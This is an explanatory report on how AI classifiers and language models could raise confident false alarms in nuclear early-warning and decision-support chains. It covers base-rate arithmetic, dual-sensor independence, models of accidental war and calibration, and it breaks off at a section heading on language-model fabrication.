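# AI errors in nuclear early warning and decision support: hallucination, false confidence and the safeguards against them

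## How missile warning works and where AI enters it

Nuclear early warning means detecting missile launches and judging whether they are an attack. The United States and Russia run the oldest and largest early-warning systems, built during the Cold War around satellites and radars. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. By some estimates, American NC3 has more than 200 component systems. Computers have been part of NC3 since the 1950s, and some governments now use, or plan to use, artificial intelligence to sort signals, combine data and advise commanders.

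The worry is that such software could report a nonexistent attack with high confidence to people who have minutes to act. No publicly known nuclear false alarm has come from an AI system, so evidence about the danger is indirect. It comes from the probability theory of rare events, laboratory measurements of AI error, the record of false alarms from older technology, published military plans, mistakes in conventional warfare, and experiments on language models and on people who receive a machine's warning. Interpreting this evidence requires understanding how a warning travels now.

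### From launch to president

*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, divides the American warning process into four steps: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment.

Infrared satellites detect a missile by the heat of its engines during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight. Once the engines stop, there is no plume left to detect, and ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the missile through the middle of its flight (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). In September 2026, the US Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, more than half a century after the first was launched (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era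 Missile Warning Satellites*). Those satellites also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Infrared sensors measure heat, and a person or program still has to work out what produced it.

Missile warning crews spend most of their effort ruling out events that pose no threat. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines a partly redacted 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, the headquarters that controls American nuclear forces. He notes that the crew at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado typically handles six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift, and that recent wars have produced hundreds of launches in a day. The manual divides the crew's task into picking out real events from aurora, solar glare, interference and satellites (detection); working out from an event's location and direction whether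 it threatens the United States or its allies (discrimination); and notifying the command centres.

Correlation combines the sensor data with intelligence reports, a process engineers call data fusion. In the warning step, operators look at automated displays and then talk to the sensor sites by voice to check that the data are valid. In the assessment step, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, weighs the sensor information and judges whether North America is under attack. The commander's judgement goes over an emergency conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president can ask the others for advice but, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, has sole authority to order nuclear use, and the military must then carry out the order.

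Few events get that far. Hayes reproduces figures from a 1985 naval thesis in which the number of conferences to evaluate a possible threat quadrupled between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Only six led to a threat assessment conference, the next level.

### The clock, and launch on warning

An intercontinental missile from Russia needs about half an hour to reach the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later a leading scholar of nuclear command, described what would happen during that time under the American procedure.

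| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the engine plume and sends the data to several warning centres at once |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and bring advisers onto the call |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and recommends one |
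| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president chooses an option, the Pentagon transmits the order, and launch crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first incoming warheads explode |

Estimates of how much of this time the president would have vary a good deal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, allows at most twelve minutes. Jeffrey Lewis allows two or three at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, an explainer on the same timeline. It probably matters where one starts counting. On Blair's schedule, a president whom staff reach at minute 4 has thirteen minutes to decide, but one who insists on radar confirmation and gets it at minute 15 has two.

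The deadline at minute 17 comes from a policy option called launch on warning, which means firing land-based missiles after sensors report an incoming attack and before the warheads land. American officials usually call it "launch under attack". The option exists because silos stand in fixed places, so an attacker can hope to destroy the missiles inside them. A history at the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, traces the idea to 1959, when the White House adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that detecting a Soviet launch would leave time to fire American missiles before they were lost. The first big warning radars, a few years later, gave about fifteen minutes' notice.

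Launch on warning also had doubters inside the government. A Carter administration critique, published by the National Security Archive (2019), argued that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but that policy should not require it. Blair's schedule gives that objection some support. American submarines would begin to fire only at minute 35 or later, after the first warheads had landed, so a president who waits would lose silo-based missiles but keep those at sea. A president may decline to launch on warning, but Lewis stresses that nobody can cancel the order after a false alarm. Under Blair's timings, the missiles would have launched several minutes before anyone could notice that nothing had exploded.

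### Two sensors, two kinds of physics

The best-known protection against such a mistake is dual phenomenology, the rule that two types of sensor working on different physical principles should confirm an attack warning. In practice these are infrared satellites and radar, and a single chance event seldom produces a false warning in both. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but radar will find no missile to track. A satellite crossing a radar beam may look like a warhead, but infrared sensors will have recorded no launch.

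It is less clear how strictly the rule applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. The Defense Department says only that two sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment its highest credibility. Blair's schedule fits the Defense Department's looser wording better, because the president is on the line and has heard the strike options by the time the radars first detect anything. A second sensor raises confidence in the final assessment, but an unconfirmed satellite report can still reach the president.

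The two streams of data are independent only until they are merged, so their independence does not protect against a fault in the merging software or in the summary that a commander reads. Procedural checks can also loosen. Hayes describes a rule in theatre warning (the faster, regional system that protects troops abroad) that requires an operator to take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis the site commander may cut this to one.

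Russia's system has the same two layers, with infrared satellites to detect engine plumes and a chain of ground radars to detect the missiles, and it also has a single leader at the top. The Soviet satellite network, Oko, went on combat duty only in 1982, twelve years after the launch of the first American Defense Support Program satellite. Most Oko satellites flew in long elliptical orbits, whereas the American ones were in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. The Russian network has also been more fragile. A fire at a control centre in 2001 cut contact with the satellites then in orbit, and Russia began launching a replacement network only in 2015. Where satellites are missing, warning depends on radar alone and comes later in the missile's flight. Saltini and colleagues point out that China's simpler, newer arrangements make it easier to install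 current technology.

### Three kinds of software that all go by the name AI

Arguments about AI in this chain often go wrong because people have different programs in mind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, distinguishes rule-based programs, machine learning and generative AI.

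A rule-based program follows rules that a person wrote, such as raising an alert when a heat signature exceeds a set value or a track follows a ballistic path. Much of the existing chain works like this. Saltini and colleagues describe preset thresholds that classify and escalate the initial alerts, and according to the workshop summary, the United States uses such "classic AI" to fuse data for tactical warning. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rule that produced it. But the program may fail in situations that whoever wrote the rules did not foresee.

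A trained classifier learns its rules from examples. Engineers show it many correctly labelled signals (missile, aircraft, satellite, glare), and it adjusts its internal numbers until its own labels mostly match. It then gives each new signal a label and a score. It fits most naturally early in the warning chain, in surveillance and in telling threats from non-threats. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, lists the attractive uses: judging from speed, shape and altitude whether a track is a missile, comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, and spotting readings that point to a broken sensor. These could well reduce false alarms, since faulty equipment has caused several of them. However, Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, observes that very little data from nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other situations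 may misread the signals in a real one. Messmer adds that people find it hard to reconstruct how a neural network, the usual form of such a classifier, reached its result.

Generative models produce new content. The important ones here are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then summarise reports, answer questions and draft advice. They would be used later in the chain, in correlation (where intelligence reports join the sensor data), in assessment, and in decision-support systems, which are software that gives people assessments or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants in a second workshop thought AI might be less risky in research and development but could pose an extreme risk in decision support.

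Whether NC3 already uses AI depends partly on what counts as AI. Participants in the 2025 workshop held that AI was already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing, and that it was unclear whether the United States was considering generative models. A few months later Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. The disagreement may be partly about whether rule-based programs count as AI, but that would not explain all of it, because the head of Strategic Command had told Congress that spring that AI would be central to modernising NC3. Shanahan's more useful point is that a language model that helps an analyst write an intelligence report outside NC3 can still shape what a president hears,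 and the people on the conference call may not know that it was involved.

### Ways of being wrong

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet system to report five American missiles. Blair considers it likely that stealthy cruise missiles launched from a submarine off the coast would reach their targets undetected.

For a classifier the two errors are tied together by arithmetic. Suppose it gives every event a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the system sounds an alarm when *s* reaches a threshold *t*. Then:

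false-alarm rate = P(*s* ≥ *t* | no attack)

miss rate = P(*s* < *t* | attack)

The vertical bar means "given". Raising *t* lowers the first rate and raises the second. For example, with invented numbers, at a threshold of 0.5 perhaps 2 in 100 harmless events would set off the alarm and 1 in 100 real attacks would be missed, while at 0.9 the figures might be 1 in 1,000 and 8 in 100. A better classifier lowers both rates, but somebody still has to choose *t*. Strategic Command makes this choice openly in the manual that Hayes analysed. Theatre warning accepts more false reports in return for speed, because short-range missiles arrive so quickly, while strategic warning, which serves the president, leaves "little room for error". According to the manual, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

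How far to believe the score depends on the system's calibration, which is the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right. In a perfectly calibrated system, P(correct | stated confidence *p*) = *p*, so about 90 of every 100 launch reports with 90 per cent confidence should turn out to be real launches. Engineers can check calibration against test launches, which are plentiful, but not against nuclear missile attacks, because there has never been one. A confident error is any wrong output that a system presents without doubt, such as when a classifier labels a research rocket an incoming warhead with a score of 0.99.

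Hallucination, a narrower term, means false content that a generative system produces and presents as fact. For example, a summary for the NORAD commander might cite a radar track that no radar recorded. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* uses the more technical name "confabulation."

A language model's errors can be harder to catch than a classifier's. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and there is always a real signal behind the label. An operator who doubts the label "missile" can check the infrared data or call the sensor site, and testers can measure in advance how often each label is wrong. A language model has no fixed list, so besides misreading a real report, as a classifier can, it can invent a launch site, a number of missiles or a second source. An invented second source is a particular problem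 because the warning procedure relies on two sensors agreeing, and a fabricated confirmation looks the same as a real one.

The two kinds of error can also combine. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks a flash as a probable launch, with a score of 0.6, and a language model then writes that satellites have detected a launch. The commander reads a false statement without the score that showed the classifier's uncertainty.

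## What probability theory says about an alarm for a very rare event

Even a commander who saw the classifier's score of 0.6 would not know the chance that the country was under attack. That chance depends on both the alarm and the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before any alarm sounded. Bayes' rule combines the two to give the updated probability of an attack.

### From an alarm to a probability

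For an attack, the rule is:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

The same rule holds for the absence of an attack:

P(no attack | alarm) = P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack) / P(alarm)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(alarm), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(attack | alarm) / P(no attack | alarm) = [P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack)] × [P(attack) / P(no attack)]

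Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 1 in 5. The left side is the odds of an attack after the alarm, and the last bracket is the odds before it. The bracket between them is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the alarm is to sound when there is an attack than when there is none.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. An infrared satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. The odds of an attack are 1 to 99,999 before the alarm and 990 to 99,999 after it, or roughly 1 to 101. Even with a system this accurate, one alarm means about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

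Counting days gives the same answer. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there will be one attack, which the system will almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. An officer who hears one of these 101 alarms cannot tell from the alarm alone whether it is the real one.

The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) uses it to assess the hunt for alien radio signals. If ten signals in a million are artificial, only about 1 per cent of the signals that a good detection algorithm labels artificial really are. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical study of screening systems, gives a more general condition for a useful alert: the expected number of false alerts must be much smaller than the expected number of real targets found. In the example there are 100 false alerts for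 0.99 real ones. For an alarm to have even a 50 per cent chance of being real, the system could produce only one false alarm in 274 years.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the true daily chance of a nuclear attack, but the false-alarm rate is plausible. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), the naval thesis behind the conference counts that Hayes reproduces, lists six threat assessment conferences at NORAD in the seven years from 1977 to 1983, all over false indications. That is a conference on between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of days.

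The base rate is much harder to check. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2018) put the chance of a nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent. Spread evenly, 50 per cent comes to about 1 in 35,000 a day, and it covers every path to war, including conventional wars that escalate. With that base rate, a single alarm in the example would have a slightly less than 3 per cent chance of being real. So even on a fairly pessimistic view of history, a lone alarm on an ordinary day is probably false.

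Even when an alarm is probably false, the risk of attack is not negligible. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear attack is nearly a thousand times the chance before the alarm. That is ample reason to wake people up and check, but nowhere near enough to justify firing.

### What "99 per cent accurate" leaves out

The system in the example detects 99 per cent of attacks and is right on 99.9 per cent of all days. But a system with no sensors that reported "no attack" every day would be right on 99.999 per cent of days. Overall accuracy is close to meaningless for rare events, because almost all the days counted are uneventful. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* that a warning algorithm's repeated correct reports of "no attack" convince operators that it is more accurate than it is.

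A stated confidence of 99 per cent can be far too high even when the classifier has not malfunctioned. Suppose engineers train a classifier on simulated data, half attacks and half harmless events, because they have no real attacks to use, and calibrate it perfectly on that mixture. The odds of an attack in the training data are even, so a score of 0.99 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. In service, the odds before any signal arrives are 1 to 99,999, so the same score means about a 0.1 per cent chance of attack. Engineers can rescale the score only if they have a figure for the real base rate, which nobody has.

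Something like this may have happened in 1960, when an American radar system reported missiles coming from Siberia. According to *Man and Machine* (2013), the alarm level it reached meant a 99.9 per cent likelihood of attack. The basis for that figure is unclear. If it assumed that an attack and a false alarm were equally likely beforehand, it implies a likelihood ratio of 999, and with the example's base rate the probability of attack would be about 1 per cent.

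### Why politics belongs in the calculation

In 1960 there was also a political reason to doubt the radar warning. The Soviet leader was in New York, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the United States while he was there. Judging the signal purely on its technical merits cannot give a probability of attack, because that probability also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. People who leave politics out usually assume even odds without noticing, which is far too high for a day without a crisis.

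If the visit made an attack ten times less likely than on an ordinary day, the base rate in the example would fall to 1 in 1,000,000, and one alarm would mean a 0.1 per cent chance of attack. In a severe crisis, the base rate might be 1 in 1,000, and one alarm from the same sensor would mean a chance of attack of about 50 per cent.

A low base rate is no reason to ignore warnings, either. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an analyst who updates the probabilities of several possible attacks as signals come in and must decide when to alert a leader. Its test case is Pearl Harbor. Each possible attack in 1941 was fairly unlikely, but the consequences were so large that this kind of reasoning might still have given decision makers valuable information.

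American procedure has taken account of politics, but crudely. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Blair's account of how NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about whether an adversary was likely to attack. A positive indication from any two of them justified a high-confidence assessment. Barrett and colleagues note that the intelligence works somewhat like a base rate. In a crisis it would already be positive, so a false alarm from one sensor would be enough for "high confidence", even though the example's numbers give only about a 50% chance that an attack was under way. NORAD also treated the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action during a crisis as a positive sign of attack, so an ordinary breakdown mistaken for hostile action could have supplied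 the second indication.

Decision-support software could also lead a commander to count the crisis twice. Suppose a program has already combined the alarm with intelligence about the crisis and reports a 50 per cent chance of attack. A commander who assumes that the figure reflects only sensor data will raise it to account for the crisis. If the program has already increased the odds a hundredfold for the crisis and the commander does the same, 50 per cent becomes 99 per cent, even though the arithmetic is correct. To prevent this, the software would have to state which evidence its figure already includes.

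### Two sensors and the software above them

Under dual phenomenology, infrared and radar should both confirm an attack. Suppose the radar in the example has the same detection and false alarm rates as the satellites, and that its false alarms are independent of theirs. Both would then give a false alarm on 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, of the days without an attack. The radar's agreement multiplies the odds of an attack by a further 990, from about 1:101 to nearly 10:1, so the chance of attack rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

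Nearly all of that gain depends on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose that whatever causes a false infrared alarm also causes one on the radar 10 per cent of the time. Both sensors then give false alarms together on 1 day in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if they were independent. A matching radar alarm now multiplies the odds of attack by only 0.99 / 0.1 = 9.9, and the chance of attack is about 9 per cent. Improving the radar in other ways would not help much, because if a fraction *c* of the infrared false alarms also appear on the radar, a matching radar alarm can never multiply the odds by more than 1/*c*. Even with 1 per cent overlap, the chance of attack when both sensors raise an alarm is only about 50 per cent.

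| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | After an infrared alarm alone | After infrared and radar alarms, fully independent | After infrared and radar alarms, 10 per cent of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (an unusually safe day) | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (an ordinary day) | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 (a crisis) | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |

Natural events seldom cause false detections in both infrared and radar sensors at once, but software easily can. A fusion model, which combines measurements from several sensors into one verdict, could make their errors dependent in at least three ways. A bug or a corrupted data feed could affect how it processes both streams. It could have been trained on a single set of simulations that misrepresented how an attack looks in both infrared and radar. Or it could let one sensor's data affect how it interprets the other's,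 so that after an infrared detection it classifies radar clutter as a missile when it would normally discard it. In each case, the output would look like confirmation from two independent sources when there was really only one.

*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes several studies by researchers connected with the Chinese military that feed several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into one model with a single output. Fusing the data this way reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps the system working when a sensor fails, and can be faster. Richter and Tom note that it does not prove that China lacks a two-sensor rule. They worry, however, that a fused verdict makes it hard to trace a detection back to the sensor behind it, and that operators under time pressure may accept one confident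 verdict in place of two separate ones. They suggest that separate assessments, each using one type of sensor, would be a sign that the rule was still in place.

In all six NORAD false alarms that Marsh describes, staff asked the sensor site, which had no indication of a launch on its display. The fault lay somewhere between the sensors and the command centre's screens, where fusion software would also sit. The check worked because people could still reach the unfused data, and operators stand to lose that access.

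### Where to set the threshold

Because attacks are so rare, lowering the alarm threshold adds many false alarms for each extra attack detected. Suppose engineers lower it in the example, so that the infrared system catches 99.9 per cent of attacks instead of 99 per cent, but the daily false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. Operators would then see a false alarm about every hundred days instead of about every three years, and the chance that any given alarm was a real attack would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The system would catch one extra attack about every 30,000 years, and over that time it would produce roughly 100,000 extra false alarms.

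Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what follows each one. Making 100,000 phone calls to detect one nuclear attack is a small burden, but the same number of alarms would be much harder to accept if each gave a president six minutes to decide how to respond. A sensible system would have a low threshold for alerting a technician and a very high one for anything close to a launch.

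Decision theory gives a rule for the higher threshold. Launching on a warning makes sense only if the chance of attack, multiplied by the cost of failing to respond to a real one, exceeds the chance of no attack multiplied by the cost of a mistaken launch. Rearranging with Bayes' rule gives a test on the evidence:

likelihood ratio > (cost of a mistaken launch / cost of a miss) × [P(no attack) / P(attack)]

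*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* proposes a test of this kind for deterrence, weighing the risk of action against that of inaction. With the example's numbers, if a missed attack and a mistaken launch are equally bad, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 on an ordinary day. One sensor gives 990, which is far too low, while two independent sensors give 980,100, which is more than enough. If a leader thinks a miss is a hundred times worse than a mistaken launch, perhaps because a surprise attack would destroy the country's missiles and its government, the required ratio drops to about 1,000, which one sensor almost reaches. A crisis with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 also lowers the required ratio by a factor of a hundred. If both conditions hold, it drops to about 10, which quite a poor sensor could reach.

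Fear of a miss lowers the alarm threshold, by an amount that depends on what a state would lose by waiting. For the United States, with submarines that survive a first strike, it is hard to see how a miss could be a hundred times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake. A country with a smaller and more vulnerable force may see it differently. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about misses, unlike American military analysts. They also report that Chinese doctrine emphasizes rapid response and says very little about false alarms. These sources show what researchers and planners write, but the settings of actual Chinese warning systems are secret.

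### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to work out how often a false alarm would end in a launch. Their models differ in detail, but most of them multiply the same kinds of quantity:

launches per year = false alarms per year × P(nobody resolves the alarm in time) × P(the leader launches)

Analysts usually treat false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate *x*. The chance of at least one false alarm in a period *t* is then 1 − e^(−*xt*).

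Marsh used this approach to compare two policies in peacetime. If a president were willing to launch on a report from one type of sensor, the average wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year, because serious false alarms occurred about once a year. She called this a lower bound, since the alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president. If the president insisted on reports from both types of sensor, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the minimum she allowed for carrying out a launch order. With a flight time of 30 minutes, the alarms would have to begin within 27 minutes of each other. At one false alarm a year, Marsh put the average wait for such an overlap at more than 19,000 years.

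The larger figure, 19,000 years, holds only if the two alarms are independent. If one false alarm in ten showed up on both types of sensor, a double false alarm would come every ten years. If one in a thousand did, it would come every thousand years, still far more often than every 19,000.

The risk appears much higher in a crisis. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis, because missiles with short flight times would rule out any alternative. Using NORAD's data on false alarms, they concluded that an alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Wallace told *Peace Magazine* the same year that there were hundreds of false alarms annually, about one of them extremely serious, and that in the wrong conditions a single unconfirmed warning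 could start a war.

A simplified calculation shows how a figure like 50 per cent can arise. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it outlasts the decision time *w* is e^(−*w/y*), where *y* is the average time to resolve one. NORAD held 255 conferences to evaluate possible threats in 1983. If each side held them at that rate, there would be about 42 in a 30-day crisis. Suppose staff take two minutes on average to resolve an alarm and have eight minutes to do it (both times are invented). Each alarm then has a 1.8 per cent chance of outlasting the deadline, and there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one of the 42 will. That chance would fall to 10 per cent if staff had twelve minutes, and rise to near certainty if they had four.

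An estimate like this has two weak points. A leader may still refuse to fire after an unresolved alarm, and the alarm counts are open to dispute. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms during the Cold War, nearly three a week. Marsh, criticising an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey, objected that conferences to evaluate a possible threat are mostly routine work and that NORAD does not label them false alarms. She attributed the rise in their number to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

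Barrett and colleagues built the most complete of these models. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to an inadvertent launch, and ran it 10,000 times, sampling the inputs from ranges. They took alarm rates from the NORAD record for 1977 to 1983 and applied them to both countries. They put the yearly chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia at 0 to 6 per cent, with 2 per cent most likely. They assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days, based on the Cuban missile crisis.

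| Assumption | Median yearly chance of inadvertent war | Mean | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch on a false alarm only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the base case, about half of the risk came from calm periods, because calm lasts much longer than crisis. When both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which allowed more time for decisions, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

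Barrett and colleagues largely accept that their inputs are guesses, and the top of their range is 350 times the bottom. The least certain input is the chance that a leader would launch. They knew of one occasion when a false warning had led a leader of either country to consider an immediate nuclear response, and that leader did not launch. For events that have never happened, they began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the historical record. That method gives an average launch probability of one in three after one case without a launch, and would give one in twelve after ten.

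The same method makes the model's estimate of how often a threat assessment conference would go on to reach the president depend on how many conferences have ended harmlessly. Cutting the number of false alarms therefore raises the estimated danger of each one, so the estimated total risk falls by less than one would expect. This effect comes from estimating with very little data and is not evidence of how warning systems behave.

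History only loosely limits estimates of the risk of inadvertent war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the absence of such a war in the 37 years to 2012 rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any model whose best estimate is above about 8 per cent a year. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that the Cold War passed without one because a high risk was managed, sometimes barely successfully, and the absence of war alone cannot show whether that is right.

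*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* raises a similar problem with warning itself: the evidence behind the probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy", and it is unclear how a prudent decision maker should allow for that. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, defends the general approach, which engineers use for nuclear power and spaceflight, but sees significant challenges in applying it to deterrence. There is no record for presidents comparable to the known failure rates of a reactor's valves and pumps.

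These models are probably more useful for comparing options than for estimating how likely a war is. Barrett and colleagues ask readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends. Their alarm rates describe the equipment of 1977 to 1983. Those rates already reflect any shared faults in the old system, but a new fusion model would introduce its own, and there would be no record from which to estimate them.

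## Why AI systems can be wrong and confident: theory and laboratory measurements

A new fusion model would have no operating record, so evidence about how it might fail has to come from the theory of such models and from tests of similar ones. Classifiers and language models can both give wrong output with high confidence, for somewhat different reasons.

### How a classifier's score becomes a "probability"

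For each signal, a neural network first gives every label on its list a raw score, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into shares. For label *i* with raw score *z_i*, the share is:

*p_i* = e^(*z_i*) / [e^(*z_1*) + e^(*z_2*) + … + e^(*z_n*)]

Suppose a classifier has four labels and gives an infrared flash a raw score of 6 for missile, 2 for aircraft, 1 for satellite and 0 for glare. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Missile's share is about 403/415, so the operator's screen shows 97 per cent.

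The shares always add up to 1, so the classifier has no way to answer "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the raw scores. If the flash came from something unlike any training example, the raw scores might be −4, −8, −9 and −10. The evidence for every label would then be weak, but the differences would be the same as before, so the screen would still show 97 per cent. That figure assumes the flash is one of the four labelled things, but an operator will naturally read it as the chance of a missile. Engineers can add a fifth label for everything else, but they then need training examples for it, and the events most likely to cause trouble are those nobody thought to include.

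The usual training method also pushes the figure up. Engineers adjust the network to reduce a penalty, usually −ln(*p*), where *p* is the share the network gave to the correct label. If the flash was a missile, the penalty in the example is 0.027. Once the network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, scaling up the raw scores is an easy way to cut the penalty further. Doubling them to 12, 4, 2 and 0 raises the missile's share to 99.96 per cent and cuts the penalty to 0.0004, though the network is no better at telling missiles from glare.

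Unfamiliar input can also make a network more confident. In common designs, once an input is far from the training data, the raw scores and the gaps between them grow roughly in proportion to its distance. A flash much brighter than any in the training set can therefore get a more confident label than an ordinary one. Sometimes confidence drops on unfamiliar input instead, which is a useful hint to an operator, but operators cannot count on it.

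### Measuring calibration

The usual summary of how far a classifier's confidence can be trusted is the expected calibration error. Testers run the classifier on signals whose true labels they know and sort the results into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of labels that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of signals in it:

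expected calibration error = Σ (signals in bin / all signals) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an invented test with 1,000 signals.

| Stated confidence | Signals | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 93% | 5 | 3.5 |

The expected calibration error is 6 percentage points. The five-point gap in the bottom row is more serious than its size suggests, because at 98 per cent confidence an operator would expect two errors in 100 but see seven.

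Calibration error is an average, so it can hide a complete failure on something rare. Suppose the test had also included ten examples of a new decoy, and the classifier had labelled every one a warhead with 98 per cent confidence. The calibration error would have risen only from 6.0 to 6.9 points. Good calibration also doesn't prove that a system is useful, because a program that reported the true base rate every day would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn anyone.

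### Why warning data invite this failure

A calibration score holds only for data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and it can take two forms. In the first, the mix of events changes while each type of event looks the same, as with the last section's classifier, which was trained on half attacks and half harmless events. In the second, the events themselves look different, so P(signal | attack) is no longer what the network learned. The likelihood ratio behind the network's score is then wrong, and using a better base rate will not correct it.

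Recordings of test launches usually show one or a few missiles from known ranges, whereas a large attack might involve hundreds from silos and submarines at once. Engineers training a missile warning network would have to fill the gap with simulations, and a network can learn features peculiar to the simulator. If the simulated attacks contained less sensor noise than the real recordings of harmless events, the network could get nearly perfect test results by labelling clean data as attacks. In service, where all the data are noisy, its labels would be very unreliable, and the test results would not have revealed the problem.

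The world also changes after training. Another country may build an engine with an unfamiliar plume, or a glide vehicle that manoeuvres in the atmosphere instead of following the ballistic arc that older tracking rules rely on. Decoys are designed to look like warheads. Unusual weather can light a cloud in a way that no training image shows. Any of these could cause a false alarm or a miss, depending on which known category it most resembles.

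Military engineers also worry about this outside nuclear warning. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, describe a target-recognition system that does very well in clear weather but fails in fog, and a vision system trained mostly on desert that struggles in jungle. They argue that AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate, whereas mechanical parts tend to fail in predictable, repeatable ways. A system can reach step seven of the Pentagon's nine-step readiness scale, a prototype working in an operational setting, and still fail on input unlike its training data. The paper proposes a better checklist but reports no measurements, so it supports the claim that people who buy such systems know about the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs. An enemy can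 also cause such failures deliberately by feeding a sensor or a model input designed to get the wrong label.

### Why a language model trained only on true statements would still make some up

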